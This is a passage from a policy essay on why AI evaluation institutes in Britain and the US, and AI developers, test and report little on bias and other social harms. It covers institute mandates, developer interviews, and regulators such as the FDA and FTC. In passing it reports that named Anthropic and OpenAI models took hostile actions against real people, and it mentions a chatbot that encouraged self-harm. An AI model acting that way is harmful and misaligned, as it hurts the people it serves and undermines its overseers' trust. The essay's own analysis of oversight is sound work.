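By late 2026 the debate had largely moved from what the institute studies to what powers it has. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls the institute "highly effective" but notes that it cannot compel a company to share a model. In September the White House reportedly asked leading developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them, and access returned only after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to help build a British industry of AI testing firms, which would need a political decision to widen its mandate.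 They also warn against overstretching its technical staff.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs, praises the institute in similar terms and identifies ten gaps around it. These include no legal right to examine models, no definition of acceptable harm, and inadequate routes to compensation. The MPs also suggest a framework of digital rights, which would protect individuals through the law rather than the institute's tests.

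The institute's dependence on companies' goodwill probably explains little of its silence on bias. That dependence gives it a reason to avoid subjects that embarrass the companies, but it has reported that named models from Anthropic and OpenAI took hostile actions against real people, which is at least as embarrassing as a biased answer about careers.

### The American renaming

The United States also removed "safety" from its institute's name in 2025. When both countries announced their institutes in November 2023, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said they would work together towards the "safe, secure, and trustworthy development and use of advanced AI". Her statement, which appears in the British press release *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, also mentions safety standards, testing and shared research but names no rival country.

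The present mandate covers fewer harms and puts more emphasis on competition, including comparing American and adversary models and resisting foreign regulation. The evaluations changed in a similar direction, from jointly testing a Meta model in different languages in 2024 to counting Chinese Communist Party narratives in DeepSeek's answers in 2025.

Politics explains this case better than the British one. The change came after a new president took office, and better test methods could not explain why a measurement centre should guard companies against foreign rules. But Raimondo's statement is too general to show that bias was ever among the American institute's priorities. Some of the work also continued after both institutes were renamed, since they were still testing models together in July 2026.

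### What developers say in interviews

In September 2025, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers about why they run and report tests of social impact. Each interview lasted 45 to 90 minutes, and all ten people spoke anonymously.

One interviewee at a company said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said bias got reasonable attention but was not a priority, and that the company played it down because of the political climate. Another said the environment had become a "touchy subject", so companies reported nothing for fear of looking bad.

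Concern about reputation can also lead companies to test more. One interviewee said businesses worry about toxic language because it is already part of corporate risk management, while bias and unequal performance are less closely tied to reputation. This fits the release reports, in which developers covered sensitive content more often than any other social subject. But another interviewee said such content is also easier to measure once testers have settled on a cultural background. Both explanations would lead to the same result, so the count is not evidence for one over the other.

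Several interviewees blamed a lack of methods or staff. One said that most social subjects lacked meaningful evaluations and that designing new ones was "incredibly time consuming". A non-profit developer didn't have enough researchers to design them.

Environmental costs are a good test of that explanation because developers had already shown that they could report them. Their reporting has fallen sharply since 2022, although they still knew how to measure electricity use. Academic developers also had about 4.6 times the odds of a fuller report on these costs, and non-profits about 4.3 times, apparently compared with industry. If measurement were the main obstacle, the type of organisation should matter much less. Industry builds larger models and often rents its computers, which may account for some of the gap.

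Reuel and colleagues attribute the sparse reporting on privacy and data workers' conditions to a lack of reliable methods. That is plausible for privacy, where testers have to find out what a model has memorised, but less convincing for data workers, since a company can ask its contractors what they pay these workers.

In the published quotations, interviewees talk mostly about customers, regulation and reputation, and seldom about whom their company wants to protect. This is evidence against the referent being a conscious motive, but the researchers interviewed only ten people and asked only about social impact. The interviews also don't explain why companies pay to test whether a model helps make a virus, since those tests do little for product adoption either.

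### The case for a narrow remit

The best defence of the British exclusion is that a specialised body should test what only it can test. DSIT made this case for national security evaluations in 2023, citing governments' access to secret knowledge. A British minister called the institute's access to unreleased models "really, really unique", shared only with the United States, according to ITPro's *Reports* (2026). A university can test a public chatbot for bias without secret knowledge or unreleased models, and outsiders had already published hundreds of bias results by 2025. Government biologists who spend time testing career advice have less time to check whether models help with pathogens.

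The defence also fits discrimination, because whether a hiring tool is unfair depends on the job, the applicants and what the employer does with its scores, which a test of the model alone cannot show. In *AI Security Institute*, a written answer for the British government, Lloyd (2025) argued that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, and pointed out that data protection, competition and equality law already apply.

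But this works only if those other bodies have access to the system, the skill to test it and the power to act on the result.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares several bodies that oversee AI. American courts have used COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. It was only marginally better at this than untrained volunteers, so a statistician could easily assess it. But its maker treated the method as a trade secret, so the Wisconsin Supreme Court lacked the access needed to verify the program and had to rule on its use anyway. The court restricted the program to an advisory role and required written warnings about its limits.

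The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is much better placed because it sees a manufacturer's evidence before a medical device goes on sale and can order a recall afterwards. By early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI, 76% of them in radiology. None used generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, so most of the FDA's experience was with tools that do one job. Rost doubts that its methods will carry over easily to systems that can produce any answer.

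British regulators have had fewer resources. In 2024 a committee of MPs supported leaving AI to the regulator of each sector but called the £10 million set aside for regulators' work on AI "clearly insufficient", Tech Monitor reported. A legal analysis by the data rights agency AWO, reported by Computer Weekly, found that in areas without their own regulator, data protection and equality law often failed to protect people or give them an effective route to redress. Two years later, redress was still among the ten gaps that MPs identified.

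The Fairness Innovation Challenge, the scheme that Kyle named, supports people who develop remedies for bias, but it does not examine each new model before release, so it cannot replace an evaluator either. The institute has since moved to the Cabinet Office, according to the government's page *AI Security Institute*, so it no longer shares a department with the bias work that Kyle described.

The American consumer agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has more power. It enforces the law against unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation begun that summer, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic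 executives and people at other AI companies, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

The FTC can therefore compel companies to hand over information that the British institute has to request. Subpoenaed documents could show that a company knew its chatbot encouraged self-harm but told customers the chatbot was safe. But the FTC depends on what the company has written down. If a developer never compared the advice its chatbot gives to rich and poor teenagers, it has no results to hand over, and someone would have to run the test. No reports so far indicate that the FTC is running its own tests of frontier models. The investigation also came after the incidents, whereas the institute can examine a model before release.

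The two bodies have complementary strengths, but no institution combines them to test for discrimination. An equality regulator would need a few trained staff and a duty to do that testing, but access isn't the main obstacle. The regulator could repeat the 2024 career test on any public chatbot without classified knowledge, and much of the British institute's testing software is free to use.

The narrow remit is therefore easier to defend for the institute than for the government as a whole. A minister who takes a subject away from the best-equipped testers should be able to say who will test it instead. Kyle named programmes that deal with bias, but he did not name a body that would check new models for it.

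### How much each explanation accounts for

No study has measured the explanations against each other, so their weights are a matter of judgement, and they differ between organisations.

Commercial and reputational interests seem to have the most influence on companies' reporting on social harms. They explain why environmental reporting collapsed even though the methods were available, and interviewees described them openly. Law is the second most important influence. It can lead companies to resume reporting on a subject, but few laws yet require tests for social harms. A lack of methods matters for privacy and rare harms, though less often than companies suggest.

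Expertise and the models' growing abilities explain more of the British institute's choice of subjects than politics and the new referent do. Politics and the new referent together removed one subject, bias, which the institute was already moving away from. The referent may have had more influence in 2023, when the founders decided to concentrate on the most advanced models and on dangers that governments are best placed to study. Those decisions affected whom the institute hired, so part of the apparent influence of expertise may be a delayed effect of the referent. In the United States, politics accounts for most of the change.

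The choice of security referent probably most affects companies' tests for weapons risks and loss of control. Some developers had safety frameworks before any law required them, and these tests are expensive and attract few customers. Fear of later regulation and the wish to look responsible could each explain some of this, but neither explains why companies chose to test for extinction risks over more familiar harms such as discrimination.

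If a future British government lifted the exclusion, that would better test whether expertise or the instruction from ministers explains why the institute publishes nothing about bias. If the institute still published nothing, expertise would be the better explanation. If it resumed bias tests within months, with the same staff and methods, the instruction must have mattered more than the evidence so far suggests.
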